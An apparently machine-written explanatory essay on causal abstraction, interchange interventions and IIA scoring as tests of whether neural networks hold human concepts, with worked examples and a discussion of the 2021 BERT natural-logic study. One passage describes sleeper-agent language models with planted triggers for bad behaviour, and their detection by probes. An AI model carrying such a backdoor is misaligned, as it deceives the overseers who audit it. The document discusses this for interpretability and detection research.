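# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as tests of whether a neural network has a human concept

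## What is being asked when a network is said to have a human concept

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small, human-readable algorithm correctly describes a much larger causal system, such as a trained neural network. Researchers test such a description with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, replace an internal value with the value it takes on a second input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both the theory and the experiment belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a network does by examining its internal computations. Researchers often describe their results in ordinary words, for example by saying that a network computes whether two objects are the same. Such a claim attributes a human concept to the network, and its meaning is less clear than the experiment.

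Suppose a hospital buys a trained system that recommends treatments, and an auditor wants to know whether the system pursues the goal "keep the patient safe". The auditor finds an internal quantity that rises for mild treatment plans and falls for dangerous ones, and labels it "safe". But the quantity might instead track whether the bedside monitors will stay quiet, which matches safety in nearly all of the hospital's records but not when a sensor falls off. So before concluding anything about the system's goals, the auditor has to know that the quantity labeled "safe" means what the auditor means by the word. Even then, the system could track safety accurately without aiming at it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that representing a proposition differs from believing it or intending to make it true.

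Researchers have already met this difficulty with the word "true". In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activations, and described this as extracting the model's belief. According to Williams and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these classifiers had often learned features that correlated with truth in the training set but did not reliably carry over to other contexts.

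### Activations, directions and subspaces

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, arranged in layers. Each layer takes the list that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the small networks that serve as the running example below, that function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so a layer computes

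h = ReLU(xW + b)

where x is the incoming list, W the weights and b the constants. Training sets W and b once. The numbers in h, the layer's activations, differ from input to input. Taken together they form a vector, the hidden state, and it helps to picture this vector as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The running example needs only 16 or 32 dimensions. BERT, a language model that is small by present standards, has 768.

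Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can account for its every output in terms of weights and activations. But they lack a description in terms that a person can follow.

Looking for a concept in a single neuron, meaning one number in the hidden state h, often fails because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for concepts along directions. A direction φ is a fixed pattern of weights across the whole hidden state, and the amount of it present in h is the weighted sum φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + … over all the neurons. Several directions together span a subspace, a smaller space within the hidden state's full space, which can represent a quantity that takes more than one number to describe. *The Emergent Symbolic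 Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a much-cited example, a vector component for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased this component, a language model kept bringing up the bridge. One popular hypothesis is that a hidden state is the sum of many such concept vectors. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find support for this hypothesis for some concepts, but considerable evidence that it does not hold for all of them.

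The same survey defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. That definition is sensible for studying networks, but a network may well have concepts in this sense and still lack the human concept that a researcher uses to label one of them.

### Why a probe cannot show use

The easiest way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a separate classifier that reads some property of the input from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many labelled inputs, record the hidden states and fit the classifier to the labels. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and classifies the property as present if the sum is above some threshold. An even simpler method takes the difference between the average hidden states for two classes of examples and uses it as the direction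 to measure along.

Probes can be very good detectors, which is enough if the goal is to raise an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", language models with a planted trigger that switches on bad behaviour. A direction found by simple averaging, using question-and-answer pairs that need not relate to the trigger, separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

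Being able to decode a concept from a network's activations is no evidence that the network does anything with the information. Millière and Buckner offer an analogy in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word, since the instrument does the decoding.

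Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a gap between what probes can decode from a network and what changes its answer. They trained a twelve-layer image model to count between one and ten black shapes without error. The model cuts an image into patches and carries one vector for each patch through all its layers, along with a summary vector that it uses to produce the answer. In the last layers, probes on the patches containing objects recovered the total count more than 90% of the time, but replacing one of these patch vectors with one from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the object patches did much worse, yet copying a single object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. Probes could decode the count from the summary vector by the middle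 layers, but copying that vector changed the answer only in the final layers.

This result comes from one model on artificial images, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of it preliminary. Still, a single clear case of information that a probe can read but the network does not use is enough to refute the inference from "a probe can read it" to "the network uses it". *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested probes for behavioural states by splitting activations into many separate features, then comparing the features that carried weight in a probe with those that the model's output was sensitive to. Removing features on both lists flipped the output far more than removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe. So probes pick up some of what drives behaviour, mixed with much that does not, and the probe's weights alone do not show which is which.

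### Causal models and the running example

To learn whether a network uses a value, one has to change the value and see what else changes. Millière and Buckner adopt an interventionist view of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y exactly when some intervention on X would change Y with all other variables held fixed.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. Input variables depend on no others, no variable depends on the output variables, and the rest are intermediate. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a constant. The variable then keeps that value whatever the inputs are, and the model recomputes everything downstream of it. A neural network is a causal model in which each activation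 is a variable and the layer formula is its rule. A short algorithm is also a causal model. Because they share this form, we can ask whether the algorithm describes the network, and causal abstraction formally defines that relation.

The standard example is a puzzle from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects in two pairs, and the task is to decide whether both pairs show the same relation, that is, whether both match or both differ. The algorithm that most people would write down has two intermediate variables, here called same(1,2) and same(3,4):

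```
object 1 ---+
            +--> same(1,2) ---+
object 2 ---+                 |
                              +--> output: do the two agree?
object 3 ---+                 |
            +--> same(3,4) ---+
object 4 ---+
```

| Input | same(1,2) | same(3,4) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | yes | yes | yes |
| A, B, C, D | no | no | yes |
| A, B, C, C | no | yes | no |

On the input A, A, B, B, this algorithm outputs "yes". If we intervene by holding same(3,4) at "no" without changing the four objects, the output rule receives a "yes" and a "no" and returns "no".

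Premack introduced the puzzle in 1983, and psychologists adopted it as a test of abstract thought because it involves a relation between relations. Geiger and colleagues report in their review that humans and chimpanzees have solved it, while other primates and pigeons have not. Children can solve it from about age two with some help from symbols. Some researchers argued that solving it requires a kind of symbolic architecture that neural networks lack.

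Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a three-layer network on this task. Each object was a random vector, and the test used vectors that were not in the training data, so the network could not succeed by memorising objects. It made no mistakes, but this doesn't show how it computes the answer, because the algorithm drawn above is only one way to get the right answers. Two others have no variable for same(3,4). One computes same(1,2) and leaves the second pair to the final step. The other has a single intermediate variable that stores the identity of the first object, and does all the comparing at the end. All three algorithms give the same answer on every input, so no number of correct answers could distinguish them.

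### Three standards of sameness

Suppose a researcher does find something inside the network and labels it same(1,2). There are at least three things the label could claim.

The weakest claim is that the network's variable and the human concept have the same extension, meaning that they apply to the same things. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that methods which pick out a concept by examples leave its meaning underdetermined. His example is a vision model that learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars and, on the usual account, acquired an "airplane" detector along the way. The evidence is that one neuron is most active over the regions of an image that contain planes. Räz suggests that the neuron may instead respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, which would be hard to separate from planes in pictures of hangars.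 Sharing an extension also requires agreement on cases not yet tried. Geiger and colleagues (2025) imagine a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, but fails when arrows replace the faces. They would conclude that whatever the child had in place of same(3,4) represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

A stronger claim is that the two variables have the same causal role, meaning that the same things set their values and their values affect the same things. For example, only the objects in the first pair set same(1,2), and flipping it flips the output as long as same(3,4) doesn't change. Two variables can have the same value on every input and still have different causal roles. In the last layers of Huang and Chang's counting model, the object patches and the summary vector both carried the count, but only the summary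 vector affected the answer.

The strongest claim is that the network's representation and the human concept have the same content, meaning that they are about the same thing. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in a hidden state, from its content, which is the condition in the world that it stands for. Two representations that play the same role in an algorithm do not obviously have the same content. Geiger and colleagues found an example in BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Under their interventions, part of a hidden state behaved just as a variable for "the first word entails the second" should. But they could split that part almost perfectly into two pieces, each storing the identity of one of the words. One could describe it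 as a representation of entailment, or as a representation of two words from which later layers work out entailment.

An intervention test changes a value and records what follows, so it bears most directly on causal role. It also gives some evidence about extension, because a value taken from a given input has to act as a "yes" or a "no" once it is in place, but only for the inputs tried. Opinions differ on content. Millière and Buckner adopt Harding's three conditions for representation: the activation pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and it must be able to misrepresent the feature. A probe gives evidence only for the first. Interventions can provide evidence for the second and some for the third, since holding same(3,4) at "no" while the objects match deliberately makes it wrong.

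Whether meeting such conditions is enough to give a variable a particular content depends on one's theory of content. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that causal role captures content well in at least some cases, but they do not commit to the view that content is only causal role. Failing a fair intervention test counts against a variable's label on any theory that requires a representation to be used, but if the variable passes, the label still needs a further argument that this causal role gives the variable that content.

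## When a simple algorithm counts as a description of a network

Several algorithms solve hierarchical equality perfectly, so causal abstraction requires a description to match both the network's answers and its behavior under intervention. If holding same(1,2) at "no" changes the algorithm's output, the corresponding change inside the network should change the network's output in the same way. Defining "corresponding" is the hard part, because the algorithm has seven variables, while a network may have thousands, none of them labeled.

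### Exact transformation

The first general definition came from research on causal modelling, with no special connection to neural networks. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models with different amounts of detail can count as consistent models of the same system. Their answer was a relation called exact transformation. They stated it for models that involve probabilities. In the 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues restate it for models without randomness, which suits a network whose activations follow entirely from its input. The condition is

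τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level model (the network) and H is the high-level model (the algorithm). The letter i stands for an intervention on the network, and L_i for the network with that intervention in force. Run(L_i) is the complete list of values that the network's variables then take. The function τ (tau) converts such a list into a list of values for the algorithm's variables, and the function ω (omega) converts an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω covers. In other words, two routes from the top left of this diagram to the bottom right must give the same result:

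```
intervention on network ----- ω -----> intervention on algorithm
          |                                       |
         run                                     run
          |                                       |
          v                                       v
all values in network ------- τ -----> all values in algorithm
```

The function that maps the network's states to the algorithm's states, and the function ω that does the same for interventions, may be undefined for some of the network's states and interventions. But each state of the algorithm and each allowed intervention on it must have at least one counterpart in the network. ω must also preserve inclusion, so if one intervention on the network contains another and adds to it, the same must be true of their translations.

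This condition can be much weaker than it looks. Suppose we only allow interventions that choose the four objects. Let τ depend only on the four objects in the network's state and return the values that the algorithm's variables take for those objects. (τ can map network states that never arise to the algorithm's remaining states, so that it covers them all.) The equation then holds for any network that takes four objects as input, even one that always answers "no".

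*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) calls exact transformation "arguably too flexible" because of examples in *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019). *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a high-level model that can lose a causal link between two of its variables and still be an exact transformation of the low-level model. Rubenstein and colleagues themselves noted that a model may have many exact transformations and that they had no criterion for choosing among them.

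Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in stages. They first removed the free choice of ω by deriving it from τ. An intervention fixes some variables and leaves a set of possible states. A low-level intervention translates to a high-level one only if τ maps the low-level set onto exactly the high-level set. They then required every possible high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart, and called the result strong abstraction. Finally, they defined constructive abstraction, which they considered "the cleanest and arguably easiest to use", though they thought the weaker relations would suit some applications better. They also conjectured that under minor technical conditions every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are strong but not constructive, so the constructive definition is stricter.

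### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction requires τ to work piece by piece. We divide the network's variables into non-overlapping groups called cells. Each of the algorithm's variables gets one cell, and one more cell holds any network variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Every cell except this last one has its own map, π, from the values inside the cell to the values of the algorithm's variable.

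These maps determine τ and ω. Setting all the variables in a cell translates to setting the matching high-level variable to the value π assigns, but setting only some of them has no translation. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the equation above holds for this τ and ω. The trick with the network that always answers "no" now fails, because the map for the output can use only the network's output.

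*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives the example of 99 voters and a petition that needs more than 49 votes to pass. The voters are split into three groups of 33. The high-level model has three variables that count the votes in favour from each group, and a fourth for whether the petition passes. Fixing every vote in the first group so that 20 are in favour translates to setting that group's count to 20, whichever 20 people they are. Fixing only one voter's choice has no translation, because the high-level model does not represent individual voters.

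Geiger and colleagues show that every such grouping breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values that the algorithm doesn't need to distinguish. They illustrate the last with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird is trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. "Red" is the better description because it leaves out the exact shade, which makes no difference to whether the bird pecks.

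Constructive abstraction compares the results of whole runs under intervention. Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger version, in which each of the algorithm's rules must individually match a particular part of the low-level model. They leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction meet this condition.

### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote down the weights of a small network that has the hierarchical equality algorithm as a constructive abstraction. The objects are now just the numbers 0 and 1. The network has four inputs (x₁ to x₄), two layers of four units each, and one output, y. The first layer computes

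```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)      h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 - x4)      h4 = ReLU(x4 - x3)
```

Since ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, h₁ and h₂ are both 0 when the first two objects match. When they differ, one of the units is 1 and the other is 0. The units h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. The rest of the network uses only the two sums d = h₁ + h₂ and e = h₃ + h₄, each of which is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair. The second layer computes ReLU(d − e), ReLU(e − d), d and e. The output adds the first two of these, which together make |d − e|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

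y = ReLU(|d − e| − 0.99d − 0.99e)

The network's answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is above 0.

The paper prints the last two output weights as 0.99 without a minus sign, which must be a mistake. With plus signs, two differing pairs would give y = 1.98 and the answer "no", when the right answer is "yes". *Causal Abstraction* includes the minus signs in its formula for a larger network of the same design. If the objects are 0s and 1s, |d − e| alone would be enough. The subtracted terms matter only when two pairs can differ by unequal amounts.

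To match the algorithm to the network, we put h₁ and h₂ in the cell for same(1,2) and h₃ and h₄ in the cell for same(3,4). Each input and the output has its own cell, and the second layer goes into the leftover cell. The map for same(1,2) returns "yes" if h₁ and h₂ are equal and "no" if they aren't, and the map for same(3,4) compares h₃ and h₄ in the same way.

| same(1,2) | same(3,4) | d | e | Before the last ReLU | y | Network's answer |
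|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| no | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| no | no | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | yes |

We can now do one interchange intervention by hand, with (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source. The base's first pair matches and its second doesn't, so its first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), the output is 0.01 and the answer is "no". The source's first layer is (1, 0, 0, 0). We run the base again with h₁ and h₂ set to their values on the source. The first layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), so d and e are both 1, the output falls to 0 and the answer changes to "yes".

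The algorithm predicts this change. On the base input, same(1,2) is "yes" and same(3,4) is "no", so the algorithm outputs "no". On the source input, same(1,2) is "no". Putting that value into the base run makes both values "no", so they match and the output becomes "yes". The network gives the same answer even though the first pair of objects in its input still matches.

The output depends on the first layer only through d and e, so the four rows of the table cover every intervention that gives the two cells values that some input produces.

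The definition can also rule out an algorithm that gets every answer right. One such algorithm has a single intermediate variable that stores the identity of the first object. Nothing beyond this network's input layer can represent this variable. The pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 both leave h₁ and h₂ at zero, so by then the network has lost the information about which object came first. The algorithm that computes same(1,2) and leaves the second pair to the final step does meet the definition, because it is a coarser description of the same network. To get this description, we move h₃ and h₄ into the leftover cell.

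### Translation

In the hand-built network, each cell contains only the information for one high-level variable. Trained networks are rarely organized this way. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers looked for a grouping of neurons that would work in the network trained on hierarchical equality and couldn't find one, but they found a match after rotating the space of activations.

A rotation is one kind of translation. A translation replaces a model's variables with new ones through an invertible function, so the new values determine the old ones. Unlike constructive abstraction, which discards detail, translation keeps all of it and only changes which quantities count as variables. For neural networks, the translation usually acts on the activations of one layer, and the invertible function is called the alignment map.

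*Causal Abstraction* includes a small example. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer holds the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

```
u1 =  0.94 x1 + 0.34 x2
u2 = -0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2
```

The answer is "yes" when 1.28u₁ + 0.60u₂ equals 2 (coefficients rounded), which happens only when both inputs are 1. Each of the two neurons depends on both inputs, so neither can be the cell that stores the value of x₁.

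With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing the stored value of x₁ with its value on the source should make both stored values 1 and change the answer to "yes". If we copy the neuron u₁ from the source, the hidden layer changes from (0.34, 0.94) to (0.94, 0.94). The weighted sum is then about 1.77 instead of 2, so the answer stays "no". If we first rotate both hidden states back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 0). Copying the first coordinate from the source then gives (1, 1), which becomes (1.28, 0.60) when we rotate it forward again. The weighted sum is now 2 and the answer is "yes". The hidden layer stores x₁ along a direction that involves both neurons.

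Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, where the translation comes from a suitable class of functions. That class could contain only rotations, all invertible linear functions, or all invertible functions. The choice matters because, if every invertible function is allowed, then under mild conditions on the network, every network that gives the right answers implements every algorithm for the task.

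Their own example of a strange translation is a circuit with two internal variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether objects 1 and 2 match, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. Nobody would naturally say that this circuit compares objects 3 and 4 and then combines two results. But if we keep D₁ as same(1,2) and define same(3,4) as "D₁ and D₂ agree", the change of variables is invertible, and the translated circuit is exactly the usual algorithm for hierarchical equality.

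In the original circuit, holding D₁ at "no" has no effect on the output, because nothing uses D₁. To reproduce the effect of holding same(1,2) at "no" in the algorithm, we also have to replace the rule for D₂, which produces the answer, with a new rule, "objects 3 and 4 differ". In the rotation example, by contrast, we only moved the hidden state to a point that the input (1, 1) would have produced. Both cases satisfy the same definition, but the original system uses the variable we named only in the rotation example.

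### Approximate abstraction

A trained network that departed from the algorithm on even one intervention in a million would fail these definitions, so they are too strict for most practical purposes. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern therefore introduced approximate abstraction, which measures how far apart the two sides of the equation are.

In the general form that Geiger and colleagues give, a researcher must choose a way to compare two states of the algorithm, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that combines the comparisons into one number. One of their examples compares ordinary addition with a model that can add only multiples of ten. Suppose we translate between them by rounding every number down to the nearest ten. The models agree on 14 + 23, since 10 + 20 is 30 and 37 rounds down to 30. But 17 + 25 is 42, which rounds down to 40, while the simpler model adds 10 +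 20 and gets 30. The two models disagree by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5 if all pairs are equally likely.

The largest error is 10, and Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's measure uses the largest error rather than the average. This matters to anyone relying on the description, because the average error can be small even when the description fails completely on a rare intervention. The average also depends on how often each kind of intervention comes up in the test. Geiger and colleagues leave these choices to the user, and point out that safety may require a perfectly faithful description on some inputs but not on others. Interchange intervention accuracy is one set of choices. It scores each swap only on whether the outputs agree, then averages the scores.

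Whether we accept approximate descriptions also affects what we can say about a network's mistakes. Suppose a network handles hierarchical equality well, except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as a match. The usual algorithm then describes the network approximately, while an algorithm with that exception written into its rule for same(3,4) describes it perfectly. If we always prefer the more accurate description, we have to say that the network correctly computes "the same, or this particular pair" and makes no mistake. To say that it has misrepresented two different objects as the same, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

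Geiger, Harding and Icard offer some reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm. Simpler algorithms may predict behaviour better in general, and a larger system around the network may treat the wrong answer as an error and push the network towards correcting it. These reasons are sensible, but they aren't part of the definition of abstraction. Yet without such a reason, we couldn't say that the network has the concept of sameness and sometimes misapplies it.

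### Which interventions the definition covers

The hand-built example included a rule for reading same(1,2) from the units h₁ and h₂. For most networks, nobody knows such a rule in advance, so researchers use inputs to construct the map. They run the network on an input and record the activations in the cell. Then they run the algorithm on the same input and assign its value of same(1,2) to those activations. They leave the map undefined for activations that no input produces.

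So the label is a stipulation, and the evidence for it comes from the interventions. The proposed match can be ruled out before any intervention if two inputs produce identical activations in a cell but the algorithm gives them different values, because then no consistent map from activations to values exists.

This procedure also limits the definition to interventions that give a cell values it takes on some input. In *Causal Abstraction*, the larger hand-built network takes four objects drawn from three shapes, which makes 81 possible inputs. This gives 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources, one for each intermediate variable. *Causal Abstraction* includes code that checks all of these interventions.

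Such a check can miss cases where the network and the algorithm disagree, as the small network shows. No input can make h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. But we can set both units to 1 ourselves and choose a second pair that matches, so that e is 0. Because h₁ and h₂ are equal, the map gives same(1,2) the value "yes", and the algorithm's output should be "yes". In the network, however, d is 2, so y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the answer is "no".

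Beckers and Halpern's original definition requires each cell's map to assign a value to every possible state of the cell, so the intervention refutes the match as we set it up. Geiger and colleagues let the maps be undefined for some states, and Geiger, Harding and Icard explain in a footnote that constructive abstraction, as they use it, concerns only interventions constrained by what the network does on its inputs. By that standard, the intervention doesn't count against the match.

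Lorenz and Tull distinguish the two standards, calling the restricted one interchange abstraction. They show that it is constructive abstraction limited to values that arise from the low-level model itself. It is weaker because the equation has to hold in fewer cases, so more algorithms can satisfy it. They justify using it on practical grounds, since researchers often can't check a condition on arbitrary activations.

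Besides convenience, a good reason for the restriction is that a state no input can produce plays no part in how the network normally works. The network may well behave strangely in such a state for reasons unrelated to how it compares objects, and it would be too strict to reject an otherwise accurate description because of that behavior.

But the restriction leaves open what the units encode. Suppose we change the map to assign "yes" to same(1,2) only if h₁ and h₂ are both zero. The new map agrees with the old one on every value that the inputs produce. It also gives the right prediction when both units are 1, since it assigns "no" to that state. (Neither map works for arbitrarily large activations.) So "the two units are equal" and "both units are zero" are different accounts of how the network stores sameness, and no swap between real inputs can distinguish them.

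## Interchange interventions and how they are scored

With 81 possible inputs, a computer can check every swap. There are too many possible sentences to do the same for them, so researchers run a sample of interchange interventions and report the share in which the network's output matched the algorithm's output under the corresponding swap. This score depends on both the network and which pairs of inputs were sampled.

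### The procedure

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the procedure with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, holds the sum somewhere in its hidden layer, and then adds z. We can call the place that supposedly holds x + y the site. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, one test goes like this:

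1. Run the network on the source and store the activations at the site.
2. Run the network on the base, overwrite the activations at the site with the stored ones, and let the rest of the network compute its output from there.
3. Do the same in the algorithm. On the source, x + y is 9. With 9 in place of x + y, the algorithm's output on the base is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The network passes if it outputs 12. If the output stays at 6, the base's own sum, the swap had no effect. An output of 15 suggests that the site also carried z, because 4 + 5 + 6 is 15. An output of 9 suggests that the site held only one of the two digits.

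A single pass proves little. The network would also output 12 if the site held y + z, because 1 + 5 + 6 is 12. (A source of (4, 5, 7) would tell these two hypotheses apart.) Researchers therefore test many pairs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ L(bᵢ; site ← sᵢ) = H(bᵢ; V ← sᵢ) ]

Here bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source of the i-th pair, and n is the number of pairs. L(b; site ← s) is the network's output on the base when the site's activations are replaced with those from the source. H(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's output on the base when the high-level variable V is set to its value on the source. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

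If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the test only checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer, which is all that ordinary accuracy measures. Other pairs put the network into a state that it wouldn't reach on the base alone, such as a stored sum of 9 when the first two digits are 1 and 2. Algorithms that give the same answer on every ordinary sum can give different answers after such a swap.

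IIA also differs from a probe's accuracy. Geiger and colleagues designed a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, using three hidden units. The first unit computes x + y, the second computes x + y + z, the third computes z, and the output copies the second. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, but swapping in that unit's value from another input never changes the output. The swap therefore gives the predicted answer only when the base and the source have the same x + y. Across all pairs of inputs made from the digits 0 to 9, this gives an IIA of 6.7%.

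### Choosing the pairs

A swap that does nothing scores badly on addition because the expected output changes for most pairs. It can score very well on tasks with only two or three possible answers, because the expected output may stay the same for most pairs. If it stays the same for 90% of them, and the network gets the base inputs right, the swap scores 90%.

A test set can easily end up with mostly no-change pairs by accident. Suppose we test same(1,2) in the hierarchical equality task, and draw each object at random from 20 shapes. The first two objects match in only 5% of inputs. The swap should change the answer only if they match in exactly one of the two inputs, base or source, which happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs. The other 90.5% are no-change pairs.

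It helps to split the score into two parts. If q is the share of no-change pairs, then

IIA = q · (score on no-change pairs) + (1 − q) · (score on change pairs)

With q at 90%, an IIA of 95% is compatible with failing half of the pairs that should change.

For this reason, some researchers count only the change pairs. Geiger and colleagues called these pairs "impactful" in 2021 and calculated each site's success rate from them alone. A swap that does nothing then scores zero. But counting only change pairs can be misleading in other ways, as the scores of four kinds of swap in a network that solves hierarchical equality perfectly show. In the balanced sample, each of the two intermediate variables is "yes" for half of the inputs, independently of the other.

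| Effect of the swap | 20 shapes, all pairs | 20 shapes, change pairs | Balanced, all pairs | Balanced, change pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 90.5% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| The whole hidden state is copied | 90.5% | 90.5% | 50% | 50% |
| The answer always flips | 9.5% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Only same(1,2) is copied | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copying the whole hidden state makes the network give the source's answer. That answer matches the predicted one whenever same(3,4) has the same value in the base and the source, which is nearly always the case in the sample with 20 shapes. The sample needs more pairs in which same(3,4) differs between the base and the source. Dropping the no-change pairs doesn't help.

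The swap that always flips the answer gets a perfect score on change pairs, so its failure shows up only on no-change pairs. No-change pairs also test whether the network treats different examples of one value as equivalent. Suppose the base is A, A, B, B and the source is C, C, D, E. The first two objects match in both, so the algorithm's answer stays "yes". If the network's answer changes, either its codes for "A matches A" and "C matches C" aren't interchangeable, or the site also carries information about the second pair. A variable for sameness has to pass this test, since sameness shouldn't depend on which objects are the same.

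In some tasks the variable can change without changing the answer. Suppose a network answers "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1, and the second input is 0. If we change the network's stored value for the first input from 0 to 1, it should still answer "no". This intervention checks whether the rest of the network combines the values as the algorithm does.

So it is best to report the two scores separately, along with the score that a swap with no effect would get. Without these, we can't tell whether an IIA of 90% is excellent or worthless.

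### The 2021 experiment on sentence inference

Geiger and colleagues first used this approach at scale on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Their sentences came from a template with negation, adjectives, adverbs and quantifiers such as "every" and "not every". For example, "every silly professor sells not every book" is neutral with respect to "every silly professor sells not every chair".

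The proposed algorithm came from natural logic, a method of drawing inferences directly from the words of a sentence. The algorithm compares matching parts of the two sentences, starting with single words, and combines the results into relations between phrases and then between whole sentences. It has 14 intermediate variables, one of which stores the relation between the two object phrases. In the example above, "book" and "chair" are unrelated. If we replace the value of the object-phrase variable with its value from a source whose object phrases are identical, every part of the premise counts as equivalent to its matching part in the other sentence, and the algorithm's answer changes from neutral to entailment.

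Geiger and colleagues trained two networks, BERT and a BiLSTM (an older kind of network that reads text in both directions). BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on the test sentences, and the BiLSTM reached 46.3%. Both networks also saw labelled pairs of phrases during training, which partly taught them the values of the intermediate variables. Without these pairs, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. Training on the pairs makes it less surprising that BERT can compute the relation between two phrases, but it doesn't settle whether BERT uses that relation when it judges whole sentences.

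Testing every possible site would have taken too long, so for each variable the researchers tried only the vectors at the positions of the words the variable concerns and of the special markers that open the text and close each sentence, in 11 of BERT's 12 layers. They sampled 1,000 examples the network had answered correctly and ran all one million ordered pairs for each variable and site. The 14 variables and 11 layers made 154 experiments, which took 1.15 hours each on average.

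They summarized the results differently from IIA. For each variable, they looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output and at least one swap was impactful. For almost all variables, they found a sizeable set in BERT and much smaller sets in the BiLSTM. The largest set for the object phrases came from a vector in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise's object phrase.

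The clearest result comes from the comparison with probing. Geiger and colleagues trained probes on 12,800 examples to read the same relations from the same places. The probes could read the relation between the object phrases at nearly every place tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. This difference remained after they subtracted each probe's accuracy on a control task with random labels, a standard correction for probes that memorize.

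The phrase "largest set" may make the evidence that BERT follows the algorithm sound stronger than it is. The researchers picked out each set because the description worked on it, and we cannot predict from the sentences whether a new example belongs. Requiring one impactful swap rules out sites where swaps never have an effect, but this is a weak requirement for a set that may contain thousands of swaps. Geiger and colleagues say that their analysis holds only on these subsets, and they call the result a partial realization of the algorithm, which seems right.

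### How precise a score is

An IIA computed from a sample is an estimate, but papers often report it without a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score as an average over two distributions that the researcher must declare, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. The question is then how far the sample's score may be from the true average.

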